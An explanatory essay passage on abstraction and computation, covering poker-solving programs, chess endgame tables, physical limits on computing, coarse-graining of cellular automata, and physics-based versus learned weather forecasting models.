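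Interference shrinks as a model gets wider, because the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1 divided by the number of dimensions. In a layer with 5,120 units, the typical overlap is about 0.014. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore propose that this is much of the reason language models improve steadily with size. In their toy model, a network with little superposition stores only the most common features, and extra width lets it add rarer ones. A network with strong superposition already stores all the features, and extra width reduces the overlap between them, so the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. The open language models they examined behaved like the networks with strong superposition.

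If that is right, a wider model can predict better with the same features because it confuses them less often. But the researchers defined the toy model's features, while a real model has to learn its own, so the result doesn't rule out that larger models also draw distinctions that smaller ones never learn.

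## Poker programs as computing power grew

Engineers who write poker programs choose the categories themselves, whereas researchers can only infer a language model's categories from its activations. In small games, the engineers can also calculate exactly how much each choice loses. Better computers and methods raised the size of the largest solved poker game from about 4 million decision points in 2005 to about 14 trillion in 2015. Poker therefore provides a record of what people did with an abstraction once they had the computing power to use a finer one, or none at all.

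### The game tree

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each stage. The heads-up game has only two players, and in its limit version the rules fix the size of every bet.

A game tree has a branch for every card that might be dealt and every bet a player might make. Players cannot see each other's private cards, so many places in the tree look the same to the player who has to act, and game theorists treat these as one decision point. A strategy gives the probabilities of folding, calling and raising at every decision point. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When one player wins whatever the other loses, no strategy can guarantee a better result against every opponent than an equilibrium strategy does.

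A strategy's exploitability is how much more per hand a perfect opponent who knows the strategy can win from it than from an equilibrium strategy. Poker researchers measure it in thousandths of a big blind, a forced bet at the start of each hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin.

Most strong programs since 2007 have computed their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself many times. For every action at each decision point, it keeps a regret, which is roughly how much more it would have won by always taking that action. It then plays each action that has a positive regret with probability proportional to that regret. If the regrets are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, it raises three times in four and calls once in four. Its average strategy approaches an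 equilibrium. The program must store these numbers for every decision point, so memory usually limits the size of the game it can solve.

### Grouping hands and bets

Limit hold'em was far too big for the solvers of the 2000s, so engineers solved a smaller version and used its solution to play the real game. They shrank the game mostly by grouping hands of similar strength. Average strength alone is a poor guide for this. A hand that wins half the time whatever cards come and a hand that is equally likely to become unbeatable or worthless both average 0.5, but they play differently. Some engineers therefore averaged the square of the strength, which is 0.25 for the first hand and 0.5 for the second.

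In no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, engineers also grouped bets. A program might include only two bets, one equal to the pot and one of all its chips, and it had to treat any other bet as one of these. One rule chooses the bet that is closest in ratio. If the program includes bets of 100 and 200 and the opponent bets 150, the program treats the bet as 200, because 200 is only 1.33 times 150, while 150 is 1.5 times 100.

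### Finer groups and weaker play

As computers improved, engineers used finer groups, assuming that a small game closer to the real one gives a stronger strategy. The team that solved the largest such game had usually won the annual competition for poker programs. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested the assumption on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and the dealer turns up one shared card after the first round of betting. The game is small enough that Waugh and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly, and they measured it in thousandths of a bet per hand.

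When the small game treated all private cards alike for both players, its solution had an exploitability of 755.8 in the real game. Separating kings from the other cards lowered this to 272.2, but also separating queens from jacks raised it to 359.9. In all three versions, the players knew only whether the shared card paired their own. Exploitability was higher still, at 491.0, for a player who saw every card exactly but planned against an opponent limited to the finest of these groupings. Allowing more bet sizes could also increase exploitability. In a no-limit version, it was 238.0 when both players could bet only all-in, and 373.3 when they could also bet the size of the pot.

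A game with six possible moves shows how this can happen. The row player picks A or B, the column player picks a, b, c or d at the same time, and the column player pays the amount in the table.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player does best by choosing B eight times in nine, which guarantees an average of 5.33. Suppose an engineer simplifies the game so that the row player has only B and the column player only c. The solution is to play B, which never earns less than 5 in the full game. If the engineer refines the small game by adding A, its solution becomes A, which earns 8 against c. In the full game, the column player answers with d, and the row player gets nothing. Adding A let the row player exploit a weakness that only the simplified opponent had.

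Adding options for the opponent can also lower what a strategy guarantees in the full game. If the column player has only a and b, any strategy that plays B at least 62.5 per cent of the time solves the small game and guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding c leaves a single solution, which plays B only 54.5 per cent of the time, because B does badly against c. That strategy guarantees only 3.27 in the full game. The small game still lacks d, the move that would have pushed the row player back towards B.

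In rate-distortion theory, an extra bit never makes the best code worse, because the losses are fixed in advance. In poker the losses depend on the opponent, whom the engineer has also simplified. Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's own groups never hurts if the opponent in the small game has every option of the real one. In Leduc hold'em, with that condition met, losses fell as expected across three groupings of private cards, from 219.3 to 69.0 to 55.2. But a small game that represents one player in full is usually still too big to solve.

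Some of the harm might come from chance, because a small game can have many equilibria and a solver returns only one. Waugh and colleagues therefore calculated the least exploitable equilibrium for each grouping. The finer grouping was still more exploitable than the coarser one, at 357.7 compared with 272.2.

### Limit hold'em without groups

From 2011, a faster calculation method let researchers measure the exploitability of programs for limit hold'em itself. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) list the results for University of Alberta programs in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 article in *Science*. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, along with each program's average loss to Cepheus, the program that solved the game.

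| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 program had much finer groups than its predecessor and lost less to Cepheus, but it was far more exploitable. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to its engineers solving the small game in separate fragments, so it is not a clear example of the pathology in Leduc hold'em. The 2012 program used the same groups as the 2011 one, but its algorithm searched for the least exploitable strategy those groups allow, and its exploitability was 65 per cent lower. Much of the 2011 program's weakness therefore came from how its engineers solved the small game.

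Cepheus did not group hands of different strength. Limit hold'em has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Bowling and colleagues merged decision points that are equivalent by symmetry, which left 1.38 × 10¹³. This reduction is about 23-fold, close to the 24 ways of relabelling the four suits, which are interchangeable in hold'em. Merging equivalent decision points is also an abstraction, but it loses no information, so a program can use it regardless of how much memory it has.

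Storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded and compressed the numbers, which reduced the total to 10.9 terabytes on the disks of 200 computers. The computers made 1,579 passes through the whole game in 68.5 days, using 900 years of processor time. Cepheus ended with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays perfectly against it for 12 hours a day over 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck alone would make that person's average result vary by about 0.64 thousandths per hand. They therefore call the game "essentially solved" if exploitability is below 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand, because a lifetime of play could not establish a smaller edge with 95 per cent confidence.

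### Libratus and DeepStack

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the version researchers use, where each player starts with $20,000 and can bet any whole number of dollars. No computer can store a number for each one. In January 2017, the program Libratus beat four top professionals at this game by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by its makers Brown and Sandholm, describes how the program combines coarse planning with fine calculation.

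Before the match, Libratus solved a smaller version of poker to get a plan for a whole hand. This version did not group hands in the first two betting rounds, but it sorted the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million groups, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million groups, or about 1,900 hands in each. During play, Libratus followed the plan only in the early rounds. From the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand again without grouping any cards, and when the opponent made a bet that was not in the plan, it calculated a response to that exact bet.

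Re-solving part of a poker hand is risky because the best play in one part of the game tree depends on what the player would have done in others. If a program assumes that the opponent follows the coarse plan, an opponent who plays differently can exploit it. Libratus looked for a strategy that left the opponent no better off than under the coarse plan, whichever hand the opponent held. In one reduced version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm measured an exploitability of 41.3 for the coarse plan alone, 397 after unsafe re-solving of the last round, and 9.84 after safe re-solving. In another, the unsafe method did better than the safe one, but the added detail helped reliably only when the coarse plan constrained the new strategy.

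Libratus also refined its plan between sessions. Each night it calculated responses to some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used most often and its plan handled worst. A supercomputer did both the planning and the playing, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017).

Other researchers developed DeepStack at the same time. At every decision, it starts from the actual cards and bets, looks a few actions ahead, and uses a neural network to estimate everything beyond that point, without ever computing a plan for the whole game (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). The researchers trained one of its networks on 10 million random poker situations that they had solved beforehand. Looking four actions ahead cuts the game from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes cuts it further to about 10⁷, which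 a single graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

DeepStack won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, though Brown and Sandholm point out that these players were not specialists in the heads-up game. Moravčík and colleagues also tested four older programs that relied on grouping throughout, using a method that estimates the least an ideal opponent could win against a program. All four lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, over four times as much as a player who always folds. The researchers could not beat DeepStack with the same method, which suggests that it is much harder to exploit but does not prove it.

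DeepStack still sorts the players' possible hands into 1,000 groups before passing them to its network. These groups affect only its estimates of distant play, and it treats every hand separately when deciding what to do now. Both programs therefore represent the current decision in more detail than later ones.

### Grouping in 2026

Engineers still group hands, and recent work concerns which groups to use. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, ran a standard solver for only 10 to 500 passes on endgames with ungrouped hands, recorded each hand's value at every decision point, and grouped hands with similar values. The ranking of hands by value settled after about ten passes, long before the strategy did.

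In one of the games, players use the same private cards with two sets of shared cards, and the pot is divided between the two sets. With 200 groups based on a single ranking of hands, the exploitability was 1.7 per cent of the pot. With only 20 groups based on the hands' values during play, it was 0.8 per cent, so in that game how the hands were grouped mattered more than having ten times as many groups. In ordinary hold'em, hand strength already captures most of what matters, and the new groups usually had a modest advantage.

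The improvement in ordinary hold'em comes partly from hands such as the ace of hearts with the two of spades when three hearts are on the table. The hand is weak, but nobody else can hold the ace-high flush, so its owner can bluff more often. Grouping by strength puts it with other weak hands, while grouping by value during play separates it from them. Expert players call cards like the ace of hearts in this hand blockers.

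The features used to group hands can also come from human vocabulary. In *Abstraction Agent*, their other paper, Li and Huang (2026) gave a language model a description of a game and asked it to propose features for comparing hands, such as how close a hand is to the strongest possible one. The model scored every hand on these features, and a standard clustering algorithm formed the groups. With 100 groups, exploitability was up to 62 per cent lower than with groups based on expected hand strength. The language model might have been repeating what it had read about poker, so Li and Huang also invented a betting game about rovers crossing different kinds of terrain. In that game, the model's features did better than a simple ranking at every number of groups. The poker figures come from only two endgames, and the gain depended on using one of the most capable language models.

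*Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) states that finer groups should generally give better strategies but still sometimes increase exploitability. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) reports that a learned grouping with enough capacity reproduces the game's own structure. But with a poor grouping, looking a limited distance ahead and estimating the rest sometimes worked better than planning the whole game.

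### Chess endgame tables

Chess has no hidden cards, so a computer can solve its endings by working backwards. It lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks those that are checkmate. Any position from which a player can move to a checkmate is a win in one. If every legal move leads to a position the opponent wins, the position is lost. The computer repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

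Programmers have completed such tables for all of the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program with the tables plays these endings perfectly by looking up each move, without concepts such as a strong pawn or an active king. The longest forced win takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Much of that win looks aimless even to strong players, who normally play toward intermediate goals. Griffiths attributes the use of such goals to limited computation. Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred, so the same method soon becomes impractical.

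### Physical limits

This multiplication is called combinatorial explosion. Each doubling of computing power covers only one more yes-or-no choice, so even enormous growth in hardware adds little depth. Physics also sets a ceiling. In 1962, the biophysicist Hans Bremermann argued that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second, a figure he got by dividing its energy, mc², by Planck's constant h. The physicist Seth Lloyd derived a similar bound in 2000:

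operations per second ≤ 4mc²/h

A one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd's ideal computer would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, so nobody expects to build one. In 2002 he estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang.

The next table compares the games with these limits. It assumes one step for each position or decision point, which greatly understates the computation needed. Cepheus, for example, used more than 4 million processor cycles for each decision point that remained after merging suits. The fast machine in the table performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, about as many as the largest supercomputers.

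| Game | Positions or decision points | Fast machine | Lloyd's ideal kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 3 × 10¹⁴ | under a millisecond | negligible |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 8 minutes | negligible |
| Chess | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁹ years | a millionth of a second |
| No-limit hold'em | 10¹⁶¹ | 3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 6 × 10¹⁰² years |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ years | 6 × 10¹¹¹ years |

More computing power will bring eight-piece chess endings and somewhat larger versions of poker within reach. Physics permits a complete table for chess, but memory is a greater obstacle than time. At one bit per position and Lloyd's figure of about 10³¹ bits per kilogram, the table would need more than 20 trillion kilograms of storage. For Go and no-limit hold'em, even the universe's 10¹²⁰ operations fall short of a complete table by a factor of at least 10⁴¹. Even a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each black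 or white, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, which is more than 10¹²⁰.

However, solving a game does not always require listing all its positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, after examining only about 10¹⁴ of its positions. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 heaps of up to 1,000 objects, there are about 10³⁰⁰ positions, but a player can find a perfect move by writing the heap sizes in binary and checking whether each column contains an even number of ones. If every column does, as with heaps of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110), the player about to move will lose against perfect play.

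Nim has a short rule for perfect play, so structural compression succeeds where enumeration cannot. Nobody knows such a rule for Go or chess. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. This rules out a fast method that works on boards of every size, but it does not rule one out for the ordinary board of 64 squares.

The number of decision points can also exaggerate a game's difficulty. Much of the 10¹⁶¹ figure for no-limit hold'em comes from the freedom to bet any number of dollars, and most of the distinctions it counts barely affect the result. Brown and Sandholm note, for example, that a bet of $101 hardly differs from one of $100.

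### Machine groups and human groups

If no short rule exists, any player of Go or no-limit hold'em has to treat some different situations as the same, however powerful its computer. This limits how many groups a player can have, but it doesn't determine which ones. Libratus had 1.25 million groups for the last betting round alone, far more than a person could learn or name. According to an answer in a public question session with Brown and Sandholm (The Winnower, 2017), the program could bet between a tenth of the pot and 20 times the pot, and it used extreme sizes where people never had.

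Some human categories remain in these programs because they reflect the structure of the game. The suits are interchangeable for any player, and a blocker is useful whether or not anyone has named it. The features in *Abstraction Agent* suggest that expert vocabulary is a good source of such distinctions when a program can use only about a hundred groups, but they don't show that it would still help with a million.

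Cepheus had no need for human concepts, so its strategy for limit hold'em can be compared directly with human advice. It matches the conventional advice never to start a hand by just calling as the dealer, which it does only 0.06 per cent of the time. Some strong players like to make the last allowed raise in the first round as the dealer, but Cepheus does so less than 0.01 per cent of the time, and hardly ever even with a pair of aces. It also plays more hands than most people do when the opponent is the dealer. Bowling and colleagues worked out these points with a former professional player, Bryce Paradis. Cepheus plays without such rules, but a person who wants to learn from its 11 terabytes of probabilities has to summarize them.

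## Cellular automata and weather forecasts

Cepheus needed no summary of limit hold'em because the game was small enough to calculate in full. Predicting a physical process involves a similar choice between simulating every detail and finding a summary that changes by its own rules. In simple artificial worlds called cellular automata, one can prove that a particular summary works. Nobody can prove this for the weather, but forecasters have seen for seventy years what more computing power gives them.

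### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. The simplest ones, called elementary automata, have a single row of cells that are on (1) or off (0). A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns on or off to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. Rule 30 is

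new state = left XOR (cell OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Starting from a single cell that is on, the rule produces the rows 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The center column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and looks like a series of coin tosses.

The obvious way to find the nth entry in this column is to run the rule for n steps, which takes about n²/2 updates, or 5 × 10¹⁷ for the billionth entry. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. Rule 150, which turns a cell on if an odd number of the three cells are on, has a shortcut. If the starting row counts as row 1, the state in row n one column away from the centre depends only on whether n in binary ends in an odd or an even number of zeros. For the billionth row, this means checking at most 30 digits.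 In arithmetic modulo 2, the formula for rule 30 has just one more term than the formula for rule 150, the product of the cell and its right neighbour.

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the central column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether both states are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth entry always takes at least about n operations. The first billion entries do not settle into a cycle, and 500,025,038 of them are on, but neither fact proves anything about later entries.

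Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof runs the rule sideways, using the fact that a cell's left neighbour follows from the cell, its right neighbour and the cell's next state. If two adjacent columns repeated from some step onwards, every column to their left would repeat from the same step with the same period. A column far enough to the left is still off for a full period after that step, because the pattern has not reached it, so it would stay off for ever. But the left edge of the pattern is always on and eventually reaches every column. Nobody has extended this argument to a single column.

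The third question concerns irreducibility. Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible, but he has no proof, and such proofs are rare because they have to rule out every possible method. Until the 1990s, people similarly assumed that nobody could compute a digit of pi without computing all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe then showed that this was wrong for binary digits, though his method still takes at least about n operations to find the nth digit. Some parts of rule 30's pattern are regular. Diagonals near its left edge repeat, and *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) proves that nested structure appears on the right. Neither result gives a faster way to compute the centre column.

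More is known about rule 110, because with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. So no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour, such as whether a given row will ever die out. This is weaker than proving that there is no shortcut for computing row n, since it concerns an unlimited future and specially chosen starting rows. Some physicists still use the two ideas interchangeably, and by their usage rule 110 is irreducible.

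### Pairs of cells under rule 128

Under rule 128, a cell stays on only if it and both its neighbours are on. If we group the cells in pairs and count a pair as on when both its cells are on, the pairs also follow rule 128, with one step for every two steps of the cells. This is because a cell is on after two steps only if the five cells centred on it were on at the start. For both cells of a pair to be on, the six cells in that pair and the pairs on either side must all have been on.

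If twelve neighbouring cells are on and fill six pairs, the run shrinks to ten cells and then eight, while the pairs go from six to four in one step. If the same run starts one place to the right, it fills only five pairs, which shrink to three and then one. The summary still tracks the full pairs correctly but omits the cells at the two ends. When only the pairs matter, the rule can be run on half as many cells for half as many steps, which takes a quarter of the updates. Using blocks of N cells similarly reduces the updates by a factor of N².

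A summary of this kind is exact if, from every possible starting row,

summary of (the row after N steps) = coarse rule applied once to (summary of the row)

The same pairs fail this test under rule 30. The cells 00 00 00 and 00 00 10 have the same summary, three off pairs. After two steps, the middle pair is 00 in the first case and 11 in the second. No coarse rule can predict both results from that summary, so the discarded detail was needed.

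### Summaries of complicated rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for exact summaries of all 256 elementary rules and found at least one for 240 of them, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes, which sort automata by how complicated they look. They reported the search in 2004 in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* and gave a fuller account in 2006 in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. The table shows some of their results.

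| Rule | Block size | What the summary records | Rule for the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 cells | Whether both cells are on | 128 |
| 105 | 2 cells | Whether the two cells match | 150 |
| 146 | 3 cells | Whether all three cells are on | 128 |
| 184 | 2 cells | Number of cells that are on | A rule with three states |
| 110 | 5 cells | Whether the block is 01010 | 0 (everything turns off) |

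Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld consider it potentially irreducible. Under this rule, a cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, or if exactly one neighbour is on and the cell itself is off. Two adjacent cells that are on can therefore come from 1001, but three in a row can come only from five in a row, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. Those nine cells are the block of three and the blocks on either side of it. A summary that records, every three steps, which blocks have all three cells on therefore obeys rule 128, under which a block is on only if it and both its neighbours were on. If a cell changes in a block that is off in the summary and the block stays off, the difference can spread along the row without limit, but every later row of the summary remains the same.

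This summary loses nearly everything interesting about rule 146. It follows only solid stretches of cells that are on. These shrink and vanish, leaving the summary blank while the cells continue to form complicated patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish this kind of loss from discarding details that soon stop mattering. They also summarized rule 146 with blocks of six cells and merged only two pairs of block states, which reduced 64 states to 62. Differences within the merged pairs died out after a few steps, so this second summary keeps all the long-term behaviour, but it saves very little.

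The same trade-off appears with rule 110. The summary in the table is exact only because the rule never produces the string 01010, so the prediction is always "off". That string can appear only in the starting row. A summary that keeps all the long-term behaviour in blocks of twelve cells has 2,965 states instead of 4,096, so it takes 11.5 bits per block instead of 12.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found better examples of irreducible processes with useful summaries. One was an automaton with 14 states that can imitate any other automaton. Its designers had left parts of its rule unspecified, and once Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in suitably, a four-state summary tracked three kinds of structure that persist in the pattern. They could also construct such cases deliberately. For example, if each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, the digits are easy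 to predict however hard the letters are to predict. These examples prove that an irreducible process can have a predictable summary, but they don't show how often this happens in nature.

The summary of Rule 184 is closer to an everyday one. The rule is a simple model of single-lane traffic, in which each cell that is on is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives three states, which roughly represent empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. The summary doesn't record which of the two cells a single car is in, but it predicts exactly where the jams will be.

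The sixteen rules without a known summary are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions with on and off swapped. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they lacked the computing power to find summaries for these rules. A block of ten cells has a rule table with about a billion entries, all of which follow from the eight entries of the original rule. They conjecture that this regularity makes a summary almost certain to exist if the blocks are large enough. Their tests on randomly generated rules support the conjecture, but some of the summaries found at large scales are as trivial as the one for rule 110.

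Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven cells. There are 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to sort these blocks into on and off, too many to check one by one, but Song and Grochow eliminated most of them early and finished the search on a laptop. They found 56 new links between elementary rules with blocks of five or six cells and none with seven. They still found no summary for the sixteen rules. Hudcová and Mikolov (2021), in *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata*, cite a 2015 study by Witold Dzwinel and Krzysztof Magiera in which only rules 30 and 45 and their negations seemed to have no summary. That study could find more summaries because it allowed any number of states, whereas Song and Grochow allowed only two.

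A good choice of variables can make a chaotic system simple to describe. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of air in a room, whose molecules move chaotically, yet at the right scale the gas obeys pV = nRT, a simple law relating its pressure, volume and temperature. One critical view is that irreducibility therefore mostly reflects a poor choice of variables, but this goes too far. The gas law does not give the position of any molecule, and nobody knows of any exact summary for rule 30. If a useful one exists, more computing power would help mainly in finding it.

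### Clouds smaller than a grid cell

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the average wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. It uses the laws of physics to calculate what these averages will be a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The main global model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has roughly 860 million boxes, each about 9 kilometres across, in 137 layers.

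Most individual clouds are smaller than such a box. Modellers therefore add a parametrization, a rule of thumb that estimates the average effect of the clouds from the averages in the box. If the air near the ground is warm and moist enough to keep rising, for example, the rule moves heat and moisture upwards and produces rain. Unlike the pairs under rule 128, these averages are not an exact summary, because two boxes with the same averages can contain different clouds and so have different averages an hour later.

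With a fine enough grid, the model could simulate the clouds instead of relying on the rule of thumb. Boxes a tenth as wide cover the same area with 100 times as many columns. The time step must also be about ten times shorter, because air and waves should not cross more than about one box per step. The model therefore needs about 1,000 times as much computation, and more if the layers are thinner too. The fastest supercomputers took about 14 years, from 2008 to 2022, to become 1,000 times faster. Shrinking the boxes from 9 kilometres wide to the 100 metres that small clouds require would multiply the computation by about 730,000. Air also swirls in eddies as small as a millimetre. Simulating these would take about 5 × 10²⁷ boxes, which the physical limits on computation allow but no foreseeable machine could handle.

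Weather services already run models with boxes of 1 to 4 kilometres over individual countries, which can simulate large thunderstorms directly. In 2012, Elizabeth Kendon and colleagues compared two models of rainfall over southern Britain. In the model with 12-kilometre boxes, heavy rain lasted too long and covered too large an area. The model with 1.5-kilometre boxes was much more realistic in both respects, although its heaviest rain was too intense. It still needed rules of thumb for smaller clouds and the formation of raindrops.

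Nils Wedi and colleagues extended the comparison to the whole globe in 2020, with a four-month simulation at a spacing of 1.4 kilometres. It represented storms better than the 9-kilometre model with its rule of thumb. With the rule switched off at 9 kilometres, the storms generated atmospheric waves that were too strong. Simulation can replace a summary only when the grid is fine enough to simulate the processes summarised. As with the finer groups in Leduc hold'em, more detail in one part of a model can make the result worse if the rest is still coarse.

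### What chaos leaves for finer grids

Rule 30 starts from a row that is known exactly, so running it always gives the right answer, but forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere. In the early 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that two runs of a simple weather model gradually became completely different when their starting values differed only by rounding. This sensitivity to the starting point is called chaos.

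Lorenz argued in 1969 that more accurate measurements can extend weather forecasts only so far, because small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones and their errors spread to larger scales. If errors simply doubled every day and a half, each halving of the initial error would add a day and a half to the forecast, without limit. He estimated that individual cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

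A calculation shows why finer detail eventually stops improving forecasts. In one standard description of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to change is proportional to its size to the power of 2/3. Suppose errors in eddies of 10 kilometres take an hour to affect those of 20 kilometres. Errors at 5 kilometres then take 0.63 hours to reach 10 kilometres, those at 2.5 kilometres take 0.40 hours to reach 5, and so on. Infinitely many of these smaller steps add up to 1.7 hours, so perfect knowledge of every eddy smaller than 10 kilometres would extend the forecast by less than two hours. The atmosphere does not follow this description at every scale, so the real limit is less certain than this calculation suggests.

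Modern simulations suggest that forecasts can still improve. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes by up to five days, but would help much less with thunderstorms. They put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Most of the gain would have to come from better observations and better methods of combining them.

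### Forecasters that learn from past weather

Since 2022, neural networks have learned to forecast the weather without solving the equations of physics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues described in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts it six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step. On a grid of about 28 kilometres, it was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. A ten-day forecast took less than a minute on one specialized chip, although training had taken about four weeks on 32 of them.

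GraphCast learned to minimize the average squared error, which rewards vague forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecast that chooses one town is right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 200. A forecast of 20 in both towns is always wrong by 10, so its squared error is only 100, even though neither town will have that wind. As a result, GraphCast's forecasts lose small-scale detail the further ahead they go, and they tend to underestimate the strongest winds in tropical storms.

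Forecasters who want probabilities run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points. GenCast, a later DeepMind system, generates an ensemble in which each member is a sharp, plausible sequence of weather. It would show the storm hitting one town in about half its members and the other in the rest. Ilan Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that GenCast did better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. The comparison used weather from 2019, when ECMWF's ensemble had a coarser grid than it does now. GenCast took about eight minutes on one chip to produce each 15-day forecast.

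ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July. It reported that AIFS outperformed its physics-based model by up to 20 per cent on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. It continued to run the physics-based model alongside AIFS.

| System | Grid spacing | Time step | Steps in a ten-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
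| ECMWF physics-based model | 9 km | 7.5 minutes | 1,920 |
| GraphCast | 28 km | 6 hours | 40 |
| GenCast | 28 km | 12 hours | 20 |
| AIFS | about 30 km | 6 hours | 40 |

The learned models use a coarser description of the atmosphere than the simulation and take far longer steps. They can do this because they learned from decades of weather data what tends to follow from a given set of averages, including the effects of clouds that the averages omit. In automaton terms, they estimate the coarse rule from examples instead of deriving it from the fine one. No exact coarse rule exists, so they can at best predict the average result, as GraphCast does, or the range of possible results, as GenCast does.

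These models still depend partly on simulation. They are trained mainly on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which fills the gaps between observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model. They usually also start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather produced in the same way. Much of what they learned therefore came from simulation, and the comparison of running times does not include the computation this took.

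A model that learns from examples is also weakest where examples are scarce. A rule estimated from past storms, unlike the laws of physics, may not apply to a storm of unprecedented strength. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from one network's training data and found that it could not forecast them from what it had learned about weaker cyclones. It did better when the training data contained equally strong cyclones from another ocean. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than the leading learned models, which tended to predict values too close to past records.

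Learned models can also give a false picture of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Tobias Selz and George Craig ran one of them, Pangu-Weather, from starting points with extremely small differences. In fine-grained simulations, such differences grow quickly at first, beginning at the small scales that Pangu-Weather discards. They did not grow quickly in Pangu-Weather, which wrongly suggested that the weather is predictable indefinitely.

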